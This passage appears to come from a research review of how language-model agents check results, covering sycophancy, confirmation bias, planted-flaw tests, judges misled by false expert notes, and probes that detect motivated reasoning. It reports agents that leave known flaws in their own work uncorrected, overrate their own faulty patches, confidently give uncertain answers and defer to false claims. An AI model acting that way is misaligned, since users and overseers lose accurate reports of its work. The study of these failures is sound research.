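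These two responses need different remedies. A reminder to look at the sidebar might have helped GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5 had already looked at it and needed to question the tests. This is only one task, so it is weak evidence of how often either model makes either mistake. Across the benchmark, both models passed 56.5 per cent of tasks.

The full results suggest that agents often fail to find problems that they could easily fix. The best agent, Grok 4.6, passed only 59 per cent of tasks. When Yao and colleagues gave five of the agents a description of the bug, all five passed at least 96 per cent. In an analysis of 14 agents, they reached the part of the application containing the bug in 75 per cent of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50 per cent. Some agents that reached the right part but missed the bug never performed the actions that would have revealed it, while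 others saw it and failed to recognise it. Yao and colleagues do not give separate rates for these two failures, so the drop does not show how often agents overlooked a bug they had seen.

Agents also chose weaker checks when nobody told them how to test. Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to try the application in a browser but left the browser available. GPT-5.6 Luna then used it in 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6, compared with all 200 when they had the instruction. Both agents still read the code, ran commands and sent requests to the application, but they mostly skipped the check closest to what a user would experience.

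### Planted flaws and newer models

The best evidence against general neglect comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). In one test, Anthropic asked the model to analyse a dataset using a small code base. Either the data contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code handled the data badly, for example by recording broken measurements as zero. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 all identified the problem in every case without being told to look for flaws. This makes it hard to argue that current models neglect evidence of every kind.

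The test resembles the planted-flaw design described earlier, but Anthropic does not describe varying whether the flawed result was welcome. The test therefore can't show what a model would do if a flaw produced the answer the user hoped for. Claude Opus 5 missed none of the errors, so it had no missed-flaw gap on these problems. But Anthropic calls the errors obvious, and a model that finds every obvious error could still miss subtler ones more often when they lead to a welcome result.

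Anthropic also tested how carefully Claude investigates before it acts. In simulated scenarios, the model had to find out why a computing job was failing. The evidence was confusing, and a hasty investigation could lead the model to take a healthy machine out of service. Claude Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time. But the right decision in every scenario was to do nothing, so a model could score well by being cautious instead of thorough. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 for this reason. Including scenarios with faulty machines would help distinguish thorough models from cautious ones.

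A third test examined whether Claude would check a colleague's suggestion. The colleague supplied a command for an unfamiliar tool and asked for something similar, but the command would not have worked. Claude was supposed to consult the documentation before running anything, and Claude Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. This test comes a little closer to measuring sycophancy, because the model had to check something the colleague had presented as correct. But the model was checking a command it was about to run, not a result it had obtained.

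These scores are hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 5's failure to fix more than 40 per cent of the bugs in SWEeper-Bench, unless the tasks measure different abilities. Anthropic planted the flaws in data and code that the model had to use anyway, whereas an agent had to create a board, share it, log out, and log in as someone else to find the Focalboard bug. A model may notice almost any obvious flaw in the material it is using and still do too little to find flaws elsewhere.

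Agents also don't always act on the flaws they notice. Claude Opus 4.8 found every problem in Anthropic's test. It was also one of the models in Fei and colleagues' collection, where in most runs the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and left it uncorrected. Those runs were much longer than the ones in Anthropic's test, and fixing the flaw could mean redoing an experiment instead of adding a warning to a report. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Neglect in newer models may therefore come more from failing to act on obvious problems than from failing to notice them.

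A small change to Anthropic's planted-flaw test would help separate neglect from bias. Suppose the hospital's code records days with missing data as days with no missed appointments, and most of those days fall after the reminders began, so the reminders look more effective than they are. Experimenters could tell the model in half the runs that the hospital expects the reminders to work, and in the other half that it expects them to fail. A neglectful model would miss the flaw equally often in both halves, while a sycophantic one would miss it more often when the hospital expected success. The flaw would have to be subtle enough that the model sometimes misses it.

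## How large the asymmetry is across models and tasks

No study of language-model agents appears to have planted the same flaw behind welcome and unwelcome results, or counted how many checks agents run after each kind of result. So the size of the asymmetry in agents is unknown. The closest studies measure other behavior, such as how often a false hint changes an agent's answer or how readily a model gives up a conclusion.

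*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) measured the asymmetry directly in people by randomly assigning whether the same coding error led to an expected or an unexpected result. Participants were significantly more likely to find the error when the result was unexpected, and they put more effort into debugging. This is close to a missed-flaw gap, although an expected result isn't always a welcome one. The paper conjectures that people may also check welcome results less carefully. One of its examples is a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. A null result is then both expected and welcome, so an error that produces one could easily go unnoticed. However, surprising results can deserve more checking, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra debugging was biased.

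For agents, even the direction of the gap is uncertain. *Agon* (2026) reports that its automated research system sometimes drops an idea after a negative first experiment, although a bug is the more likely explanation. This is an informal observation, but if it is typical, agents check disconfirming results too little, and the gap could be zero or negative. Fei and colleagues report a similar failure in the MiniMax M3 agent with the tenfold unit error. It put the detection limit for one kind of battery damage at 122 per cent, which is more than a battery can lose, and still didn't suspect an error in its code.

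### Judges that investigated and then gave way

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how agents check results. It studied judges, which are agents that grade other agents' work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, and were told to investigate before reaching a verdict. Each judge assessed a piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted as its initial verdict. It then assessed the work three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict, so the note was false whenever the judge's initial verdict was right.

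Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate over all five sets was 18 per cent. Some of these verdicts might have changed on a fresh attempt without the note, though taking majorities makes this less likely. The note also corrected 30 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts, so giving it some weight sometimes helped.

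Brown and colleagues also counted the turns each judge took. If judges gave way because they investigated too little, longer investigations should have protected them. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave way less often in longer investigations, but the two Claude judges gave way more often. All four correlations were weak, between −0.27 and 0.23. Hard cases probably take longer and also leave more room for doubt, so the results don't show that investigating harder made the Claude judges easier to mislead.

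A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, then compared each harmful reversal with the judge's original run. In 67 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75 per cent of Opus 4.7's, the panel found that the judge had investigated much as before, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then adopted the note's verdict anyway. Counting checks would therefore miss much of the problem in the Claude judges. The open-weight judges more often stopped early or made up evidence.

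The experiment can't measure a scrutiny gap because the note always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. Researchers would also need runs in which the note agreed with the verdict, to compare how hard the judge investigated in each case.

On four of the five sets, notes that falsely claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that falsely claimed success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where false claims of success overturned more, much as false assurances had done more harm in Liu and Gao's code audits.

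### A wrong hint in a search task

Xiao and Yu, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much accuracy agents lose when a user suggests a wrong answer. They used a program to write sets of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and things, so the models couldn't rely on memory. One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time name the right author, three later records name someone else, and the rest are irrelevant. Because the program wrote the documents, Xiao and Yu knew which answer each one supported.

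The agent could take up to eight actions before it had to answer. Each action was either a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or opening one document in full. In one condition, the agent received only the question. In another, the user also said they thought the answer was Maren Corvane (the wrong author) but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The question, documents, tools and budget stayed the same.

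The confirmation score is the agent's accuracy without a hint minus its accuracy with the wrong hint, in percentage points. A score of +43.5 over 200 worlds means the agent gave 87 fewer correct answers with the wrong hint than without a hint. The table also shows how often agents opened a document supporting the right answer, and how often they still answered wrongly after opening one. In the last two columns, the figure without the hint comes first.

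| Model | Confirmation score | Opened counter-evidence (%) | Gave the wrong answer after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +43.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +42.0 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +21.5 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | +21.2 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.2 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
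| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

The small negative scores are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5 was also tested, but too many of its responses were missing for a reliable score.

The two GPT models went wrong before they had read any opposing evidence. With the hint, 79 per cent of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, against 14 per cent without it. The search tool ranked documents by matching words, so a query naming Corvane mostly returned documents that supported Corvane. Searching for the suggested name is an example of the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha defended, but it works very badly with this search tool. A tool that matched meaning might have returned documents disputing the attribution, and the scores for Luna and Sol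 might then have been much lower.

Qwen3-Next's failure is closer to a failure to check. With the hint, its searches still returned counter-evidence in 66 per cent of worlds, but it opened that evidence in only 39 per cent of those, compared with 77 per cent without the hint. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 mostly opened the counter-evidence but then gave the wrong answer more often than without a hint, so their problem was mainly in how they weighed the evidence.

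A user's belief can also be useful information. When the hint was correct, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. The confirmation score therefore measures how much an agent relies on the user. An agent can rely on the user too much without being biased towards confirming evidence.

The larger Claude models ignored the wrong hint, but the order of search results still misled them. In a separate test that limited models to three actions, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results and swapped the order of two documents, one supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26.0 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 16.5 points more often. With the wrong document first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 worlds. It never gave the wrong answer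 in those worlds, but did so in 43 per cent of the others. This shows that Opus 5 sometimes accepted an early result without checking it against an available alternative, even though no user had suggested an answer. As a control, Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt, and order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

The researchers also tested whether earlier work on a dead end keeps agents from changing course. Without earlier work in its context, Qwen3-Next always switched to a productive line of search. It switched in 87 per cent of worlds after ten neutral steps, and in 23.5 per cent after ten steps along a dead end. The neutral steps were about as long as the dead-end steps, so context length explains only a small part of the drop. Seven other models showed smaller effects, of 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none.

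### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then gave six of the models the wrong hint plus one of two instructions: to search explicitly for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer they had seen. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the results with the wrong hint alone.

| Model | Seek counter-evidence: opened it | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
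|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling agents to seek counter-evidence recovered nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy and about two-thirds of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. Telling them to read both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one candidate can follow that instruction without looking for another.

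GLM-5 gained 30.1 points with the instruction while opening hardly any more counter-evidence. It had lost only 21.2 points to the hint, so the instruction must have done more than undo the hint's effect. Even without a hint, GLM-5 had declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of worlds, and the instruction may have led it to choose one more often. Xiao and Yu didn't test the instructions without the wrong hint, so we can't separate a reduction in bias from a general improvement in accuracy.

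MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, possibly because its leading hypothesis was sometimes already the right author. In those cases, looking for evidence against that hypothesis would turn up three documents supporting the wrong author.

### Changing an answer when the evidence changes

*DERELAB*, by Sadhu and colleagues, reports the largest gaps. It measures belief revision. A model reads general rules about invented objects and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether a particular object has some property. The model then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each. A program works out the correct answers. In the default-reasoning tasks, the facts include exceptions to the rules and claims from sources of differing reliability. In the inheritance tasks, subcategories inherit properties from their categories unless a new fact blocks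 this.

The gap is calculated only from updates that arrive after the model has answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after strengthening evidence − accuracy after weakening evidence

On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0 per cent of strengthening updates and 3.5 per cent of weakening ones, a gap of 93.5 points. Gemma-4-12B scored 95.0 and 86.8 per cent, a gap of 8.2 points. Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, for a total of 20 combinations of model and task type. They could test 19 of these for significance and found a significant gap in 17. They cite Gemma-4-12B as an example of a small but reliable gap, though the smallest significant gap was 0.8 points.

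With default reasoning, GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4 per cent of the weakening updates as weakening, but it revised its answer correctly after only 20.3 per cent of them. It seems to have interpreted the evidence correctly without acting on it, like the Claude judges that reached the right conclusion and then followed the note.

GPT-5-mini labelled each update after giving its new answer. When Sadhu and colleagues had six other models label the update before answering, five became worse at recognising weakening evidence. Gemma-4-31B's recognition rate fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent. GPT-5-mini was not in this test, so its 95.4 per cent recognition rate may overstate what it recognised before it answered. Reversing the order did not remove the bias gap, which grew in five of the six models and barely changed in Gemma-4-31B.

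A general preference for answering "yes" or a tendency to ignore updates could produce the same gap. A model that always said "yes" would be right after strengthening evidence and wrong after weakening evidence, a gap of 100 points. A model that ignored every update and repeated its last answer would also have a gap of 100 points.

Researchers can test for a preference for "yes" by looking at cases where a model has said "no" and then receives evidence for "yes". A model biased toward its earlier answer would stick with "no" too often, while one biased toward "yes" would switch readily. Sadhu and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis, but their data are public and include some conversations where new evidence restores a defeated conclusion, so others could make the comparison.

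The gaps vary too much between tasks with the same three answers for a fixed preference for "yes" to explain them fully. GPT-5.1's gap was 93.5 points on default reasoning but 24.6 on inheritance, and GPT-5-mini's was 66.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. But a model might fall back on "yes" only when it finds the rules hard to follow.

Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, almost removed the gap in the one direct comparison. Qwen3-32B's gap on default reasoning fell from 67.0 points to 0.8. Most of the reduction was a real improvement, because accuracy after weakening evidence rose from 30.7 to 87.3 per cent. About a seventh of it came from a drop in accuracy after strengthening evidence, from 97.6 to 88.1 per cent. On inheritance, the gap fell from 29.5 to 6.5 points.

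This is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and Sadhu and colleagues did not repeat the test of the thinking version with the questions reversed. The order could matter, because a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 had no gap on default reasoning in the original order but a 25.9-point gap in the reversed order. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap on default reasoning was among the largest.

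### Comparing the results

The table lists these figures alongside the experiment on people and Liu and Gao's code audits. None of the model results measures a scrutiny gap.

| Study | What it measured | Who supplied the hypothesis | Who took part | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* | Detection of the same coding error behind expected and unexpected results | Participants' own expectations | People | Significantly more detection when the result was unexpected |
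| Liu and Gao | Vulnerabilities missed after false assurances, compared with true notes | A program-analysis tool | 11 model configurations | Up to 19 points |
| Brown and colleagues | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | A supposed domain expert | 4 models acting as judges | Up to 40% |
| Xiao and Yu | Accuracy lost after a wrong hint | The user | 9 models | −2.0 to +43.5 points |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Accuracy after strengthening evidence minus accuracy after weakening evidence | The model's previous answer | 9 models, one also with extended thinking | −0.7 to +93.5 points |

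Averaging these numbers would make no sense, even though most are in percentage points. Brown and colleagues count only verdicts that were initially correct, Xiao and Yu score every world, and Sadhu and colleagues compare two kinds of evidence after a "yes". The same behaviour can also score well in one study and badly in another. For example, an agent that ignored everything it was told after the question would be unaffected by Xiao and Yu's hint or Brown and colleagues' note, but it would have the largest possible gap in *DERELAB*.

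More capable models were not consistently less biased. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost as much accuracy to the wrong hint as the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna did. Brown and colleagues found the Claude and open-weight judges about equally susceptible. Size seemed to help within some families, though. Haiku 4.5 was the only Claude model with a clear loss from the wrong hint, and the smallest Gemma 4 model had a gap of 59.7 points on default reasoning, compared with less than 10 for the 12B and 31B versions.

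We also can't call one model family resistant in general. Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy when given the wrong hint, but gave up 18 per cent of its correct verdicts when it read the false note. The wording may explain much of this difference. Xiao and Yu's hint came from an unsure user who asked the agent to check, whereas the note reported an expert's confident conclusion. In a related test on Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues found that claims had more influence when they were worded with "definitely" instead of "might", and when they came from a domain expert instead of another model. Asking the judge to check for a problem influenced it much less than asserting that the problem existed.

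The task may matter more than the model. Across the ten configurations in *DERELAB*, the rank correlation between the gaps on default reasoning and the gaps on inheritance is about zero. Ten is a small sample, but this result doesn't support the idea that each model has a characteristic amount of bias that carries over between tasks. Brown and colleagues also saw large differences between sets of tasks, with fewer reversals on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks about the state of a file system. They suggest that judges reverse less often when they can run tests, but they didn't measure how easy each task was to verify.

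Results from data analysis also depend on the set-up. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given a belief preferred final analyses that fitted it, though they weren't asked for any particular result. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to select the results that best matched a hypothesis, but the estimates barely moved. Both experiments measured which analysis an agent chose or what it found, not how it checked the result.

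## Whether the asymmetry follows the user or the agent's own hypothesis

Xiao and Yu's search agents lost accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer, while Sadhu and colleagues' models failed to give up their own answers. Neither study varied whether the same claim came from the user or the model, so neither shows whether the source matters. That comparison is needed to tell whether the asymmetry reflects sycophancy or confirmation bias.

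### What each view predicts

The table gives the scrutiny gap that each view predicts as the source and plausibility of the claim change.

| View | The user states the claim | The agent states it and the user is neutral | The agent and the user disagree | The claim is implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gap | No gap | Agent checks results that contradict the user | Gap remains |
| Bias towards the agent's own hypothesis | Gap only if the agent adopts the claim | Gap | Agent checks results that contradict its own claim | Gap remains |
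| Reasonable use of prior knowledge | Gap if the claim is plausible | Gap if the claim is plausible | Agent checks the less plausible result | Gap reverses |
| General neglect | Little gap | Little gap | Agent checks few results of any kind | Little gap |

The gap reverses in the last column because a result that confirms an implausible claim is surprising, so a reasonable agent would check it harder.

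Experimenters could tell every agent that its score depends only on whether its conclusion is correct, so that what the agent imagines a grader prefers doesn't affect the second column.

### An experiment that would separate them

Suppose the hospital is comparing two new layouts, A and B, for its appointment letters. The agent knows nothing about either, and the experiment has four steps.

1. Before seeing any data, the agent predicts which layout will lead to fewer missed appointments and gives a one-sentence reason. In other runs, the same words come from the user, or from a third party such as a consultant who has left the project. In a fourth set of runs, nobody makes a prediction.
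2. The agent reads a record of 20 earlier trials at other hospitals. The predicted layout won either 16 of them or 4, which makes the prediction plausible or implausible.
3. The agent runs an analysis on the hospital's data. Experimenters decide whether the result confirms the prediction by swapping the labels A and B, so the numbers stay the same.
4. In half the runs, the code contains a planted flaw. Experimenters count the results that the agent checks and the flaws that it misses.

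Predictions from the user, the agent and the third party require eight conditions each. When nobody makes a prediction, a result can only agree or disagree with the record, so four conditions are enough. That makes 28 conditions, or 2,800 runs at 100 per condition.

The user and the third party should both say that they have seen only a description of the layouts. Then, if the agent still favours the user's prediction over the third party's, the reason can't be that the user knows something the agent doesn't.

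Experimenters should add some runs in which the agent predicts A and the user then says they expect B. These runs show whether the agent checks results harder when they contradict its own prediction or when they contradict the user's.

### One possible pattern of results

The figures below are invented scrutiny gaps, in percentage points.

| Who made the prediction | 16 of 20 trials support it | 4 of 20 trials support it | Average |
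|---|---|---|---|
| User | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Agent | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| Third party | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| Nobody | 15 | −15 | 0 |

In the last row, the first figure is how much more often the agent checks results that disagree with the record. The second is the same figure with its sign reversed.

The agent makes some reasonable use of prior knowledge, since it checks surprising results more often even when nobody has made a prediction. But prior knowledge can't explain the first row, where the user's prediction is implausible. A reasonable agent would check confirming results harder there, but this agent checks disconfirming ones harder. General neglect can't explain a gap of 45 points either.

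The second row is evidence against a bias towards the agent's own hypothesis, because the agent treats its own prediction exactly as it treats the consultant's. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on each average is about 7 points, so a small bias could still exist. Sycophancy best explains the extra 30 points for the user's prediction.

If the effects of plausibility and source add together, plausibility raises the gap in one column and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so averaging the two columns removes its effect. The effects may not add if the agent already checks nearly every surprising result, because it then can't check many more.

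The planted flaws would show whether the unequal checking does any harm. If the agent's miss rate is also about 30 percentage points higher when the flawed result confirms the user's prediction, the checks it skipped would have found those extra flaws. If it misses flaws equally often in welcome and unwelcome results, the extra checks on unwelcome results achieved little.

### Hiding the model's own answer

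If agents protect their own claims, hiding an earlier claim from them should make them change it more often. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this mainly on the small model Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then saw the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and could change its answer.

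The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The experimenters invented the adviser, so they could give every kind of advice on every question. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
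| All advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All advice, with the first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer made the model much less willing to change it, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to another model. Simple copying doesn't explain this well, because when the experimenters replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model rejected the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time.

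The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far its confidence should have moved, given its initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. For example, a model that is 80 per cent confident should fall to 63 per cent when an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, the larger shift would lower confidence to about 37 per cent, enough to reverse the model's answer.

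Kumaran and colleagues conclude that neither sycophancy alone nor confirmation bias explains these results. They define confirmation bias as giving supporting advice too much weight, and they could not properly test for it when the first answer was visible, because confidence was already close to its maximum. Nickerson's broader definition could well include sticking with one's own answer despite opposing advice because that answer is visible.

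The results suggest that a model's own written claim can influence it even without a user who wants a particular answer. But the model had no code or data to check, and the advice came from a supposed third party. The other models that showed the effect, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, are also old. The two tendencies could have opposite effects in an agent. Favoring its own hypothesis might lead it to look for a bug behind an unwelcome result, while giving contradictions too much weight might lead it to abandon the hypothesis without checking anything.

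### Removing the names from a debate

In some experiments, models give up their own answers more readily than they defend them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, read another copy's answer and then answer again. When the two answers differed, they measured how often a model adopted the other copy's answer and how often it kept its own. They split the difference into two parts:

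share adopting the other's answer − share keeping their own = difference in belief + effect of the labels

The difference in belief is how much more plausible the model finds the other answer. Because all the copies are the same model, this difference should average to zero over many questions. The label effect is how much the model's choice depends on which answer the prompt marks as its own.

On a set of exam questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the other copy's answer 60.8 percentage points more often than it kept its own. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing whose answer was whose, the difference fell to 2.4 points. Models followed the other copy much more often than they stuck to their own answers, although a Mistral model stuck to its own on mathematics problems.

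This study is a good model for testing whether the asymmetry follows the user or the agent's own hypothesis, because it kept the arguments the same and changed only who appeared to have made them. But it measured final answers, and the other party was another copy of the model, so its results can't show whether an agent would skip a check to please a user.

### When a model reviews its own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on checking. Models wrote patches for reported software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In the baseline, the model saw its patch in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other two conditions, it rated the patch either in the same response in which it wrote the patch or in its next turn. The project's tests determined which patches worked.

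In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a working patch above a faulty one in about 99 per cent of pairs. That share fell to 92 per cent when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89 per cent when it gave the rating in the response that contained the patch. It overrated faulty patches more than working ones, so the effect would matter most when a patch was faulty. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent even when the prompt placed them in Claude's own earlier turn.

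GPT-5 could evidently recognise its faulty patches, because it did so in the new conversation. The user wanted a working patch in every condition, so a wish to please the user doesn't easily explain the difference. But a model that has just delivered a patch may avoid admitting that it is bad in order to seek approval. An experiment could test this by telling the model that the user would rather hear about a fault now than later.

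When Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's message but told the model that it had written the patch, ratings usually changed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Experimenters therefore can't make a claim the agent's own just by telling the agent that it is. They may also underestimate the bias if they put someone else's claim in the agent's earlier turn, so the agent in the separating experiment writes its own prediction.

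*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly reports that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared in a user's message. The average shortfall was 64.5 per cent. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes the models tested as 14 open-source models without extended reasoning.

Both studies are about noticing flaws, which is closer to checking than changing an answer is, but neither compared flaws behind welcome results with flaws behind unwelcome ones. An agent that is too easy on all its own work could miss both equally often, which would make its missed-flaw gap zero.

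### Signs of motivated reasoning inside a model

A model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer, so some researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's behaviour from these numbers.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to study three small models answering multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a hint from an expert, from an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or from a tag in the question's formatting. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and studied cases where its written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

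Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes ranked a motivated case above a non-motivated one 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, they detected motivated cases better than a GPT-5-nano monitor given the full text. In one Qwen model, a probe could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all in the middle, and with 95 per cent accuracy near the end.

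The hint presented as the model's own earlier answer changed answers most often, followed by the expert's. This seems to indicate a bias towards the agent's own hypothesis, but the prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning for that supposed earlier answer, which invites it to defend the answer. The expert's hint came with a request to think step by step instead.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences in which a model commits to a user's wrong answer. In conversations with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a user described a personal stake in a topic and then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. The models could usually answer these questions correctly without the conversation. Duszenko stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence, had the model finish it 20 times, and recorded how many of the final answers were correct. A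 sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these anchors were most common 5 to 15 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In all four models, probes detected the coming agreement with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78 per cent at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it.

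That conclusion is too strong, since 68 per cent is well above chance. It also doesn't fit well with Mirtaheri and Belkin, who predicted motivated answers before any reasoning, although the two studies used different probes and predicted different things. Perhaps the prompt creates a leaning that the reasoning then strengthens. Duszenko's count of 1,462 anchors in 101 sycophantic traces, or about 14 per trace, is also puzzling. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice without recovering, so a trace with 14 anchors would need repeated recoveries.

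Neither study gave models a result to check. A model that settles on an answer early might well skip checks that could overturn it. To show this, researchers would have to find that the probe's signal predicts which results an agent leaves unchecked.

### Whether sycophancy is one mechanism

An asymmetry that follows the user might have several internal causes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with users' false claims, agreement with their true claims, and praise. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activations without it from the average activations with it, which gives a direction in activation space. In a Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers and nearly unrelated by layer 25. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement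 made the model agree with more false claims but hardly affected the other two behaviours.

Models differ in how they represent other kinds of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares how models represent giving up a factual correction under pressure and endorsing a user's opinion after first staying neutral. The similarity between the two representations was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An intervention that reduces both kinds of sycophancy in one model may therefore reduce only one kind in another.

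Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The responses looked much alike, but the model's activations separated the three kinds of agreement perfectly. One would expect different prompts to produce different activations, so this alone shows little. The activations were still 96.7 per cent separable when only the social situation differed, though the probe may have been detecting the situation. Removing the directions specific to each kind of agreement barely changed the model's behaviour, and all three kinds relied largely on the same attention heads (the components that move information between words).

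None of these studies compared how much agents favor a user's claim with how much they favor their own. Researchers could do so by finding one direction in the model's activations from runs where an agent leaves a user's welcome result unchecked, and another from runs where it leaves a result that supports its own prediction unchecked. If suppressing the first direction made the agent check welcome and unwelcome results equally when the claim was the user's, but not when it was the agent's own, that would be strong evidence for two mechanisms.

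### When the agent adopts the user's expectation

An agent usually begins by restating its task. If the hospital writes that it expects reminders to have worked, the agent may put "Hypothesis: reminders reduce missed appointments" in its plan. If it then checks unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, the difference could be due to the user's expectation or the agent's own hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues created the same ambiguity when they prompted their agents that they were social scientists with a particular belief.

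One of Duszenko's examples shows a user's suggestion becoming part of a model's reasoning. The user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about events at tectonic plate boundaries. The model initially favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the tsunami and leaned towards the user's answer. Here the mention of the tsunami reveals where the idea came from, but 41 per cent of the Llama model's anchors were plausible-sounding false reasoning. Someone who read only one of those might think the model was defending its own idea.

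After the agent has written its plan but before it sees a result, researchers could delete the user's expectation from the context, the hypothesis from the plan, both, or neither. If the gap in checking disappears when they delete only the user's expectation, the agent was following the user. If it disappears only when they delete the hypothesis, the user supplied the claim but the agent's own text sustained the bias. Deleting the expectation would work better than having the user withdraw it, because an agent that had read both messages might guess that the user still hoped for the original answer.

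## What makes checking more even, and whether it improves answers

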